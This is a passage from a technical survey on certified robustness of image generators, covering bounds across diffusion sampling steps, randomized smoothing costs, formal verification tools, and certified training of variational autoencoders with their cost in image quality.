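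$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon(\hat s)=\sup_{W_2(q_0,p_0)\le\varepsilon}\;\underset{t_0\le t\le T}{\text{mean}}\;E_t(\hat s,q_0).$$

The supremum covers every shifted distribution, but the error within each one is still an average over pictures and noise levels. If an attacker moves every picture by at most $\varepsilon$, the supremum includes the distribution of attacked pictures, so the risk limits the average damage from such an attack but not the damage to any particular picture. The shift can also be very uneven, since moving one picture in a million by $1{,}000\varepsilon$ uses the whole allowance.

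The target also changes, because the risk compares the estimate with the score of the shifted data. A certificate would instead bound how far the model's own output moves.

For data in a bounded region, Luo and colleagues find the best risk that any method can achieve with $n$ training pictures. Up to constants that depend on the dimension and the size of the region, it is

$$\frac{1}{T-t_0}\left(\frac{1}{n\,t_0^{d/2}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{t_0}\right),$$

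provided that $t_0$ is small, $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{t_0}$ and $n$ is large enough for the first term to be meaningful.

The second term comes from the shift. It grows with the square of $\varepsilon$, and more training data can't reduce it. In the upper bound, its coefficient doesn't depend on the dimension. The term is smaller at higher noise levels because Gaussian noise makes nearby pictures hard to tell apart, which is also why randomized smoothing works.

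The first term, which accounts for learning $p_0$, depends very strongly on the dimension $d$. At $t_0=0.01$, the factor $1/t_0^{d/2}$ is $10^d$, so by this formula CIFAR-10 would require around $10^{3072}$ training pictures, before constants. If the original data lie in an unknown flat subspace of $k$ dimensions, $k$ replaces $d$ in the rate, even though the shifted data may leave the subspace. With $k=10$, the factor is ten billion, while the term for the shift stays the same.

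The $10^d$ is weaker support than it first appears for the claim by Qi and colleagues that "high-dimensional continuous distributions" are the obstacle. It is what learning the score requires for the hardest distribution in the region, and real pictures are evidently much easier, or diffusion models wouldn't work. Someone certifying a trained network also doesn't have to learn the score again to bound how far the network's output can move.

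The method that achieves the best rate also differs from ordinary training. It places a narrow Gaussian on each training picture and adds one broad Gaussian over everything, which keeps the estimated density from getting too close to zero where there are no samples. Luo and colleagues show that a suitable network could represent the resulting score, but they leave open whether training would find it.

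The two costs carry over to generation. If the sampler starts from the matching noise distribution, the average KL divergence from the shifted data, noised to time $t_0$, to the generated pictures is at most

$$\frac{C_d}{2(n+1)\,\tau_0^{d/2}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau_0},\qquad \tau_0=e^{t_0}-1,$$

where $C_d$ depends on the dimension and the size of the region, and $\tau_0$ is close to $t_0$ when $t_0$ is small. This result assumes that the sampler follows the reverse equation exactly, whereas a real sampler takes a finite number of steps and feeds the output of each one into the next.

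## What happens to bounds over many sampling steps?

A sampler feeds each step's output into the next, so a worst-case bound has to cover the whole chain. If each step can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of up to 1.1, two steps can stretch it by up to 1.21, fifty by about 117 and a thousand by about $10^{41}$. After a thousand steps, the bound guarantees that the image changes by at most 1 only if the starting noise changes by less than about $10^{-41}$, which is far below a computer's rounding error.

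A sampler that takes more steps over the same time takes smaller ones, so the thousand-step figure is misleading. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) prove in *TorchLean* that an Euler step, the simplest way to follow a differential equation, stretches distances by at most $1+|\Delta t|L$, where $\Delta t$ is the step size and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the equation's right-hand side. If fifty steps allow a factor of 1.1 each, a thousand steps over the same time allow 1.005 each, or about 147 in total. As the number of steps grows, the total approaches $e^5$, about 148. The total bound therefore depends mainly on $L$ and the total time.

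*Learning Single Index Models with Diffusion Priors* (2025) proves that common deterministic samplers have a finite Lipschitz constant whenever the network has one at every noise level. But a finite constant can still be enormous. For DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler, *STEP* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives the constant of a single step as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)L,$$

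where $L$ is now the constant of the noise-predicting network. Multiplying these factors over the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues gives at most about 50,000 if $L=1$ and 16 million if $L=2$, for any number of steps. In the two-point example, the ideal network had a slope of 990 at low noise.

These products can also be far too large. DDIM subtracts the predicted noise, which often pulls two trajectories together, but the formula always treats the subtraction as pushing them apart. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian and the network is ideal. DDIM then returns its starting noise almost unchanged, so the true factor is about 1, but the formula gives about 24,000.

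### Boxes that grow at every step

Another problem with bound propagation is that it replaces the true set of possible outputs with a box. For example, if a step rotates a square with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original square, even though rotation stretches nothing. If each later step applies the same rotation to the previous box, the width grows by $\sqrt2$ every time, and after fifty steps the box is about 34 million times too wide.

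*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) describes this wrapping effect for networks that control a machine, where each output affects the next input. The remedy is to bound several steps at once. In the rotation example, the fifty turns combine into a single quarter turn, and the resulting box is exact.

Bounding steps together takes a lot of computation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) lists the build-up of approximation error over many time steps as an open challenge, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the main difficulty with the combined approach. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of exact calculations grows with the number of ReLU units that could be either on or off. That number depends on how many steps the calculation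 covers. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, bounding fifty steps together would mean analysing fifty copies of a network with 860 million parameters.

Classifier-free guidance doubles the number of network copies and widens the boxes further. With a typical guidance factor of 7.5, the sampler uses 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction without it. If interval bounds put each prediction within $\pm r$, the bound on the combination is $\pm14r$. The true range would be only $\pm r$ if the two predictions always moved together, but interval bounds don't capture how the predictions vary together.

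### Attention and normalisation

Even a single step is hard to bound. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent and then enlarges it through a series of layers, including attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer.

Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the same input. If two of them both equal $x$, and $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic does not track that they are equal, so it gives a range from $-1$ to 1. Attention then turns such products into weights and multiplies those by further functions of the input, so the bounds loosen further within a single layer.

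Normalisation layers subtract the mean of a group of units and divide by their standard deviation. When the units are nearly equal, the division magnifies their tiny differences. For two units with values 0.005 and $-0.005$, the normalised outputs are 1 and $-1$. Changing each unit by slightly more than 0.005 can reverse their order and flip both outputs. Real networks add a small constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero, but the slope of the output with respect to the input can still be very steep.

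*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark that shows how hard these layers are to verify. It contains two vision transformers (attention-based image classifiers) with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept the networks shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a linear map after training because its statistics are fixed. The task is to certify labels on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel.

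### When the reverse process contracts

Real trajectories need not spread apart at every step. In *Contractive Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Tang and Zhao (2024) design diffusion models whose reverse process pulls them together. In the notation used earlier, $f(x,t)$ is the deterministic part of the forward process and $g(t)$ sets the rate at which it adds noise. Suppose that for any two pictures $x$ and $x'$,

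$$(x-x')\cdot\big(f(x,t)-f(x',t)\big)\ge r(t)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2,$$

and that the true score has Lipschitz constant $L$. The contraction condition is that, for some positive numbers $h$ and $a$,

$$r(t)-(L+h)\,g(t)^2\ge a\quad\text{at every time } t.$$

The first term is the rate at which $f$ pulls trajectories together when time runs backwards. The score can push them apart at a rate of at most $Lg(t)^2$, and $h$ leaves a margin for errors in the learned score. To control the error from finite steps, Tang and Zhao also require $r(t)-L_s\,g(t)^2$ to stay above a positive number, where $L_s$ is the network's Lipschitz constant.

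Standard models do not meet this condition. The forward process in DDPM scales down the image's pixel values as it adds noise, which makes $r(t)$ negative. Another common design adds noise without scaling them, so $r(t)$ is zero. Tang and Zhao scale them up while adding noise. When the conditions hold, score errors contribute a bounded amount of error, however long the run is. The discretisation error is at most a constant times the square root of the step size, and that constant does not grow with the running time.

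The full condition is very hard to meet. In Tang and Zhao's contractive version of DDPM, $r(t)=\tfrac12 g(t)^2$, so $L$ has to be less than one half, but the two-point score already had a slope of 12 at a noise level of 0.5. In practice, Tang and Zhao require only that $r(t)$ be positive, which is necessary for contraction but not sufficient.

The forward process also enlarges the picture, so pure noise is a less accurate substitute for the process's final state, and sampling starts with more error. For the contractive DDPM and data with a single, sharply defined peak, the bound on the squared Wasserstein error includes a term for this mismatch. Even after a long run, that term stays above about 14 per cent of the average squared length of a picture.

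In experiments, contraction helped somewhat and did not reduce image quality. On a one-dimensional problem with a deliberate score error of 0.5, it reduced the Wasserstein error from 0.7 to 0.42. On CIFAR-10, a contractive model reached an FID of 2.47, compared with 2.50 for the best standard model of the same family.

However, contraction depends partly on the choice of units. Tang and Zhao obtain the CIFAR-10 model from an existing one by rescaling the images and the time variable, without retraining. The starting noise has larger values in the contractive model's units, but the sampler also shrinks them more, so in the limit of tiny steps a one per cent change in the noise has the same effect in both models. An attacker limited to changing the noise by a fixed percentage would neither gain nor lose from the rescaling.

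Their theorems also apply only to samplers that add fresh noise, and they assume the score error is small on average, so they don't certify robustness against an attacker.

### Fresh noise can replace contraction

Bounds on total variation distance grow much more slowly over many steps than bounds on distances between pictures. Applying the same step to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them, so new errors add instead of multiplying. If each of a thousand steps adds at most 0.0001, the total is at most 0.1. *Low-dimensional adaptation of diffusion models* (2025) uses this property to analyse DDIM.

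The noise inside a stochastic sampler can turn this into a worst-case bound. Suppose a changed prompt moves the mean of step $t$ by at most $\delta_t$, whatever the current noisy picture, and the step then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The noise draws from all the steps form one long Gaussian vector, and changing the prompt has the same effect as shifting that vector. The total shift, measured in standard deviations, is at most

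$$\mu=\sqrt{\sum_t\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^2}.$$

The shift at one step may depend on earlier steps, but it is never easier to detect than a fixed shift of length $\mu$. The total variation between the two distributions of pictures is therefore at most $2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$, the formula for noisy prompt encodings with $\mu$ in place of $\epsilon/\sigma$. This bound doesn't depend on the network's steepness in $x$. Unlike the Wasserstein argument based on Mimikos-Stamatopoulos and colleagues, this argument has no unknown constant and no discretisation error, because it applies to the actual sampling steps.

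A useful bound over many sampling steps requires a small, proven limit on how much the prompt can change the predicted noise. With the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a thousand DDPM steps give $\mu\approx3.6\,b$, where $b$ is the largest change in the predicted noise. Keeping the total variation below 0.38 requires $\mu\le1$, so $b$ can be at most about 0.28. The predicted noise has a typical length of 128, so the allowed change is about 0.2 per cent. With a guidance factor of 7.5, the network's prediction for the prompt can change by only 0.03 per cent. Samplers also usually add no noise at the final step, so the bound would require adding a little there.

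Fresh noise may help in other ways. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) offers a theory of why DDIM, the deterministic sampler, produces more implausible samples than DDPM, which adds noise at each step. But that theory concerns ordinary outputs, not the worst case under attack.

### Five million network evaluations

Randomized smoothing avoids multiplying bounds because it treats the whole sampler as a single function, but it has to run that function many times. With a 50-step sampler and the 100,000 noise draws that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one event for one prompt takes five million network evaluations, or ten million with guidance. At one second per picture, that is almost 28 hours.

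A certifier can use fewer draws if a smaller radius is enough. The table gives the largest radius that smoothing can certify at 99.9 per cent confidence. Smoothing reaches this radius only if every draw gives the same answer. The evaluation counts do not include guidance.

| Noise draws | Largest certified radius | Evaluations, 50-step sampler | Evaluations, one-step generator |
|---|---|---|---|
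| 100 | $1.5\sigma$ | 5,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | $2.5\sigma$ | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | $3.2\sigma$ | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | $3.8\sigma$ | 5 million | 100,000 |

Reducing the draws from 100,000 to 1,000 saves 99 per cent of the computation and shrinks the largest certifiable radius by about a third. The total variation bound for noisy prompts needs no draws. The figure of five million is therefore a reason to choose the guarantee carefully, but it doesn't show that smoothing is impossible for diffusion models.

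One-step generators reduce the computation by another factor of fifty. Developers often make them by distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce in one or a few steps what a sampler does in many. The certificate then covers the new network, not the original model. A perfect copy would compute the same function as the original sampler, so it would stretch differences between starting noises just as much. Bound propagation would still benefit, because it would pass through one network instead of fifty.

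Few-step sampling has a theoretical limit on what it can guarantee. In *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling*, Xun and Price (2026) prove that a sampler that learns about $d$-dimensional data only through score estimates needs about $\sqrt d$ of them in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, even to get the total variation error below 0.99. A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 values, so $\sqrt d$ is 128.

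The hard case places the data near randomly chosen corners of a high-dimensional cube. At high noise, the score averages over so many corners that it looks the same whichever ones were chosen. At low noise, a query almost certainly lands far from every chosen corner, where a score estimate can be wrong without raising its average error. Queries give information about the chosen corners only in a narrow band of noise levels, and the sampler isn't given the location of that band in advance.

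This doesn't rule out good one-step generators. Samplers often produce high-quality images in a few steps, and a distilled network has learned about the data during training. But a few-step sampler that relies only on score estimates can't be guaranteed accurate for every distribution.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker promise

Another way to save computation is to weaken the certificate. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a proxy certificate, a quick test that approves or rejects each input. A simple proxy approves an input if the classifier's confidence on it exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold from unlabelled examples, using the smoothing bounds and a statistical method called conformal risk control. This limits the average share of future inputs that the proxy approves but whose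 classification an attack flips.

On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5 per cent on such false approvals, the proxy approved 56 per cent of the pictures, while ordinary smoothing certified 70 per cent. The proxy's test takes one forward pass, or 51 when the classifier also uses 50 noisy copies to choose the label, compared with 2,000 for the smoothing baseline. A second version, which runs full smoothing on any picture the proxy rejects, approved 72 per cent but used 829 passes on average.

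A yes-or-no test on pictures from a 50-step sampler would take 2,550 network evaluations for 51 draws, compared with 51 for a one-step generator. The published results are for classifiers, but the computation needed to smooth a generator would clearly fall a great deal.

The saving comes from giving up the guarantee for each input. Approving a particular picture proves nothing about it, and the false approvals could all involve one kind of input. The limit on the false approval rate also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a higher rate.

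The guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs behind any attack come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. For image generators, this fits an attacker who slightly alters an ordinary user's prompt. But a harmful prompt written from scratch may have no ordinary prompt behind it, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

### What formal verification has reached

TorchLean represents neural networks inside Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It includes exact definitions of the DDPM and DDIM steps, and of Euler steps for the deterministic sampling equation. George and colleagues also prove stability theorems, such as the $1+|\Delta t|L$ bound, and call these results "deliberately modest". The theorems don't supply $L$ for a trained denoiser or prove that its pictures are stable. But a future certificate could refer to the exact definitions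 of the sampler, which would help prevent flaws like those in the Lipschitz certification code that Brau and colleagues discuss.

TorchLean can also check bounds for trained classifiers, but the results show that it is still far from handling a diffusion model. On 30 robustness problems for handwritten digits, plain interval bounds proved none, and the best bounds checked by Lean proved six. An external program found bounds for 13, but those count as proved in TorchLean only after Lean has checked them.

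None of the 25 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues report for the 2025 verification competition contains a diffusion model. The closest is a conditional GAN, an image generator that produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance in a single pass. The networks in that benchmark have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and the pictures are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

That benchmark is manageable because its only inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network takes the generated picture and estimates the distance, so the verifier has to bound only one output. The resulting proof shows that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, but not that the picture looks realistic or that the estimate is right.

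The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of its test problems allow changes to every pixel, and others to only one. The classifier has about a sixth as many parameters as the denoising network in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and it runs once instead of fifty times.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds support for video classifiers, graph networks and changes to a network's weights, but its lists of supported layers and network types don't include attention layers or diffusion models. For networks too large for exact analysis, it can use sampling to give a probabilistic guarantee.

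Another approach is to design the generator so that verifiers can handle it. *VeriFlow* (Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) presents a generator whose whole transformation is piecewise affine, or made of flat pieces joined together, so existing verifiers can describe it with linear constraints. It generates realistic inputs for testing other networks. VeriFlow is a flow model, which turns noise into data through a reversible function instead of repeated denoising.

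## What does training for a certificate cost in image quality?

A generator with a small Lipschitz constant is easy to certify, but it can't change its output abruptly, which some data, like the two-point example, require. If the training pictures fall into two separate groups, such a generator will produce pictures that belong to neither.

### A limit for smooth generators

Let $g$ be a generator with Lipschitz constant $L$ that turns a vector of standard Gaussian noise into an image. The data have two equally common modes, or clusters, a distance of 2 apart. Suppose $g$ maps a share $p$ of noise vectors to the first mode and an equal share to the second.

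Two starting noises that lead to different modes must be at least $2/L$ apart, since $g$ stretches distances by at most $L$. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the starting noises closer than $2/L$ to the first group (including the group itself) have probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+2/L)$. None of them leads to the second mode, so this probability is at most $1-p$, which equals $\Phi(-\Phi^{-1}(p))$. It follows that $p\le\Phi(-1/L)$. The share of pictures that land in neither mode is therefore at least

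$$1-2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac1L\right)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac1L\right)-1.$$

This bound is 68 per cent for $L=1$, 8 per cent for $L=10$ and 0.8 per cent for $L=100$. It cannot be improved, because multiplying a single Gaussian number by $L$ and clipping the result to between $-1$ and $1$ produces exactly this share.

For modes a distance $D$ apart, $D/(2L)$ replaces $1/L$. Two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by 0.25 in every value are about 14 apart, so with $L=10$ at least half of the output would fall between two modes that far apart. For pictures the size of Stable Diffusion's, the same difference in every value gives a distance of about 222, and $L$ would have to be at least 8,800 to keep the share of output between the modes to 1 per cent.

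In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove the general version of this limit for push-forward models, which are generators that apply one deterministic network to Gaussian noise. Their theorem also covers a generator that avoids the gap by producing only one of the modes and therefore misses half of the data. With two equal modes 2 apart, the total variation distance between the generated and the real distribution is at least $\Phi(1/L)-\tfrac12$, or 0.34 for $L=1$ and 0.04 for $L=10$.

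A generator can be much smoother if it is allowed a few bad pictures than if it must match such data exactly. Take two Gaussian modes of standard deviation 1, centred at $-10$ and $10$. Salmona and colleagues also show that a generator needs an $L$ of at least $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$, to reproduce this distribution exactly. If 1 per cent of the samples may be bad, falling between $-5$ and $5$, and the rest are split equally between the modes, the requirement drops to about 400.

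It is still unclear whether photographs form separate modes. Salmona and colleagues suggest that one-pass generators may do well on faces because those data have no well-separated modes. If so, the limit would reduce image quality only slightly for faces. It would matter more for a model that generates both cats and trucks, unless the training data also contain images in between.

### How diffusion models get round it

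Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of generator on 50,000 samples from the two Gaussian modes. A variational autoencoder put many samples between the modes. A GAN, which learns by competing against a network trained to detect generated samples, largely avoided the gap but lost parts of the distribution. Each model left close to the minimum number of samples in the gap that its Lipschitz constant allowed. When training held the GAN's constant to 1, the GAN mostly produced a single mode. A diffusion model reproduced both modes, although its score network had a smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN.

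One likely reason is that the sampler runs the score network many times, so the whole sampler can be steep even when the network isn't. This helps image quality, but a certificate for the image has to cover the whole sampler and therefore account for its steepness.

Fresh noise offers a way around this limit. The limit applies to a generator as a function of all the Gaussian numbers it uses, which for a stochastic sampler include the starting noise and the new noise at every step. The sampler's output must still change sharply with some of these numbers, but it can be sensitive to the fresh noise and insensitive to whatever an attacker can change. As an extreme example, a generator could ignore its prompt and starting noise, draw one fresh Gaussian number, and return $1$ if it is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Its outputs never fall between the modes, and changing the prompt or starting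 noise doesn't affect their distribution. The total variation bounds for noisy prompts and noisy sampling steps work for the same reason.

A deterministic sampler can't escape this way. It can still have certificates for individual starting noises, just as a classifier has for individual pictures. But suppose it produces two equally common kinds of picture and nothing in between. By the isoperimetric inequality, the share of starting noises within a distance $\rho$ of a switch to the other kind is at least $2\Phi(\rho)-1$, which is about 8 per cent for $\rho=0.1$ and 68 per cent for $\rho=1$. No certificate of radius $\rho$ can rule out a switch for these starting noises.

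The more varied the pictures, the smaller the share of starting noises that can have a certificate. With 1,000 equally common kinds of picture, at most about 71 per cent of starting noises can have a certificate of radius 0.1, and at most 2 per cent can have one of radius 1. A model that makes sharp, varied pictures can therefore have certificates for small changes to the starting noise, but only rarely for changes of length 1, which is less than 1 per cent of the noise's typical length in Stable Diffusion.

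### Certified autoencoders: bounding the likelihood

The limit shows what a smooth generator must lose, but measuring the loss in practice requires training one. The three certified training methods below were all built for variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder turns a picture into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over a short list of numbers, called the latent. Its decoder turns a draw from that Gaussian back into a picture. Feeding the decoder standard Gaussian noise generates a new picture. The network that produces the latents in Stable Diffusion is also a VAE.

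Training a VAE maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to a picture. The ELBO rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises latents that stray from a standard Gaussian. In *Provably robust deep generative models*, Condessa and Kolter (2020) certify the ELBO against an attacker who can change each pixel value of a real picture by up to $\epsilon$ so that the model assigns it a very low probability. The certificate is a value that the ELBO can't fall below under any such change.

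The method, interval bound propagation, computes ranges for the encoder's means and standard deviations, then for the latent, and then for every pixel of the reconstruction. Training maximises the resulting lower bound instead of the ordinary ELBO. The bound still contains an average over the random latent, which training estimates from a single draw, so the certified values have some sampling error.

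The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 50 latent values. The table gives results on the test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Per-pixel limit in training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | −28.4 | none | −76.1 | none |
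| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.02 | −34.0 | −39.2 | −97.4 | −132.1 |
| 0.05 | −36.8 | −44.4 | −105.2 | −193.9 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

On both datasets in the table, training for a limit of 0.01 reduces performance by more than a quarter as much as training for a limit of 0.1. This is less encouraging than Condessa and Kolter's conclusion that robustness to very small changes reduces performance only slightly. As the limit rose, the generated digits also lost sharpness and the CIFAR-10 samples became blurs.

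The training did improve robustness. When an attacker changed ten digits by up to 0.1 per pixel, the ordinary VAE's ELBO fell from −28.3 to −114.0, while the ELBO of the VAE trained for this limit fell from −41.3 to −50.1. But this certificate concerns the likelihood the model assigns to an existing picture. It doesn't limit how a generated picture can change.

### Bounding the reconstruction

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) certifies the output picture itself. It guarantees that if an attacker changes the input by less than a given distance, the new reconstruction will lie within a distance $r$ of the old one with probability greater than $q$. The guarantee is probabilistic because a VAE draws its latent at random, so two reconstructions of the same picture also differ.

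The proof takes two steps. Let the decoder have Lipschitz constant $a$ and the encoder's mean have Lipschitz constant $b$, and fix the encoder's standard deviations as a list $\boldsymbol\sigma$. If the input changes by $\delta$, the average squared distance between the two latents is at most $b^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+4\lVert\boldsymbol\sigma\rVert^2$, and the decoder multiplies squared distances by at most $a^2$. Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$, then gives

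$$P(\text{distance}\le r)\;\ge\;1-\frac{a^2\left(b^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+4\lVert\boldsymbol\sigma\rVert^2\right)}{r^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $q$ gives a certified radius of

$$R=\frac1b\sqrt{(1-q)\frac{r^2}{a^2}-4\lVert\boldsymbol\sigma\rVert^2}.$$

This bound holds for every input, and the designer knows it before training. Barrett and colleagues also derive a second bound that is sometimes tighter.

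The experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) set $r$ to 8 and $q$ to one half. With both constants at 5 and a $\lVert\boldsymbol\sigma\rVert$ of 0.1, the radius is 0.22. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, this is a change of two brightness levels per pixel. The certificate allows the reconstruction to change by 73 levels per pixel, and by more than that almost half of the time. With both constants at 10, the radius shrinks to 0.05. Attacks suggested that the true margins were larger than the certified ones.

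The networks had three fully connected layers with 512 hidden units, small enough to train on a 2017 laptop. Barrett and colleagues found Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Smaller constants degraded the reconstructions too much, and networks with larger constants resisted attacks no better than ordinary VAEs. Within the range, more robust networks had worse reconstructions.

The constraint also affected generation. The encoders spread their latents much more widely than a standard Gaussian, probably because a decoder with a small Lipschitz constant needs latents that are far apart to produce clearly different digits. But new pictures start from standard Gaussian noise, so the decoder receives latents unlike those it was trained on. Increasing the weight of the penalty on stray latents reduced the mismatch, but it can't remove the isoperimetric limit, which depends only on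 the decoder's Lipschitz constant and the noise it receives.

### Certified training with fewer constraints

*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CIVET, a method that needs no Lipschitz constraint. It certifies that, for every change within a per-pixel limit, the reconstruction error stays below a threshold with probability at least 95 per cent.

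Interval bounds on the encoder give a range for each latent mean and standard deviation. The method then finds a box that contains at least 95 per cent of the probability of every Gaussian within those ranges. For example, if a single latent value has a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2, the interval from $-3.54$ to $4.54$ is wide enough. Interval bounds on the decoder then give an upper limit on its error anywhere in the box. The VAE can exceed this limit only when its latent falls outside the box. Training minimises a weighted sum of these limits for three boxes of different sizes.

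The encoder and the decoder each had three convolutional layers and one linear layer, for roughly 2.5 million parameters in the CIFAR-10 version. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions, where lower is better. For comparison, it also includes adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures but doesn't compute a bound.

| Per-pixel limit | Ordinary: clean / certified | Adversarial: clean / certified | CIVET: clean / certified |
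|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0023 / 0.1426 | 0.0025 / 0.0648 | 0.0027 / 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0023 / 0.1884 | 0.0027 / 0.0972 | 0.0031 / 0.0274 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0041 / 0.0340 | 0.0041 / 0.0167 | 0.0049 / 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0041 / 0.2098 | 0.0043 / 0.0760 | 0.0062 / 0.0153 |

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, certified training raised the clean error by half. The typical error per pixel value rose from 16 to 20 brightness levels, and the certificate limits it to about 32 under attack. VAEs with Lipschitz constraints did clearly worse at the same perturbation limit, with a clean error of 0.0112 and a certified error of 0.0267. But on MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, a Lipschitz VAE had a slightly better certificate than a CIVET network of similar design.

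Part of the loss in image quality comes from loose bounds rather than from robustness itself. In a preliminary test, Xu and colleagues passed a much smaller box through the network during training, centred on an attacked version of the picture. The clean error at 8/255 fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, more than a third of the way back to the ordinary network's 0.0041, and the certified error improved slightly, to 0.0151. If robustness alone had caused the extra clean error, reducing that error should have weakened the certificate.

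Training for a certificate also reduces image quality more than adversarial training, which barely changed the clean error on CIFAR-10. Neither network resisted both attacks better. At a perturbation size of 8/255, one attack raised the error to 0.0093 for the adversarially trained network and 0.0124 for the CIVET network, while another raised it to 0.0173 and 0.0087. The clearest difference was in the certified error Xu and colleagues could prove, which was five times larger for the adversarially trained network.

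Training took 296 minutes with CIVET and 45 minutes with the ordinary VAE. A version with only one box took 86 minutes, but its clean error was 0.0075 and its certified error was 0.0219. For small networks, certified training takes a few times the usual computation, which is still practical.

The method would be harder to apply to larger latents, mainly because the decoder's bound would have to cover many latents that almost never occur. With the encoder's output held fixed, the 95 per cent requirement only widens the box from about 3.4 standard deviations either side of the mean in each of 64 dimensions to about 4.7 in each of the 16,384 dimensions of a Stable Diffusion latent. But the corners of the larger box are almost 600 standard deviations from its centre, whereas nearly all draws lie about 128 away.

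A diffusion model's training loss involves only one noise level at a time, so in principle one could apply interval bounds to it with a few extra passes through the network. This would certify a single noise prediction. Certifying the finished image would still require propagating the bounds through all the sampling steps.

None of these experiments reports FID. Xu and colleagues measure reconstructions only, and an autoencoder can reconstruct pictures well and still generate poor ones. The blurred CIFAR-10 samples from Condessa and Kolter are the most direct evidence of what certified training does to generated pictures, but they come from a small network and an early method.

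### Why a denoiser has to follow its input

Adversarial training gives no certificate, but researchers have applied it to diffusion models, so it offers some evidence of what robustness does to their pictures. (The name has a second meaning. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Structure-Guided Adversarial Training of Diffusion Models*, train a diffusion model against a network that judges its output, as in a GAN, which has nothing to do with resisting attacks.)

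For a classifier, the goal is invariance, which means that the label of an attacked picture should stay the same. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, argue that a denoiser needs equivariance instead, meaning that its output should change along with the input. The reason follows from how a sampler uses the predicted noise. In the DDPM notation, the network's guess at the clean picture is

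$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

If someone adds $\delta$ to the noisy picture $x_t$ and the predicted noise stays the same, the guess at the clean picture moves by $\delta/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is ten times $\delta$ at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$. To keep the guess unchanged, the network has to treat $\delta$ as extra noise and raise its prediction by $\delta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. An equivariant noise prediction is therefore equivalent to an invariant guess at the clean picture.

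When the noise is weak, an accurate noise predictor needs a large Lipschitz constant. At a noise weight of 0.1, the correct prediction changes ten times as much as the input. In the two-point example, the ideal noise prediction has this slope of 10 nearly everywhere, while the guess at the clean value hardly moves. Near zero, where the guess flips from one value to the other, the slope is 990. Certified training that lowered the noise predictor's Lipschitz constant would suppress the useful slope of 10 as well, so it would make more sense to bound the Lipschitz constant of the guess at the clean picture.

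### When robustness costs detail and when it helps

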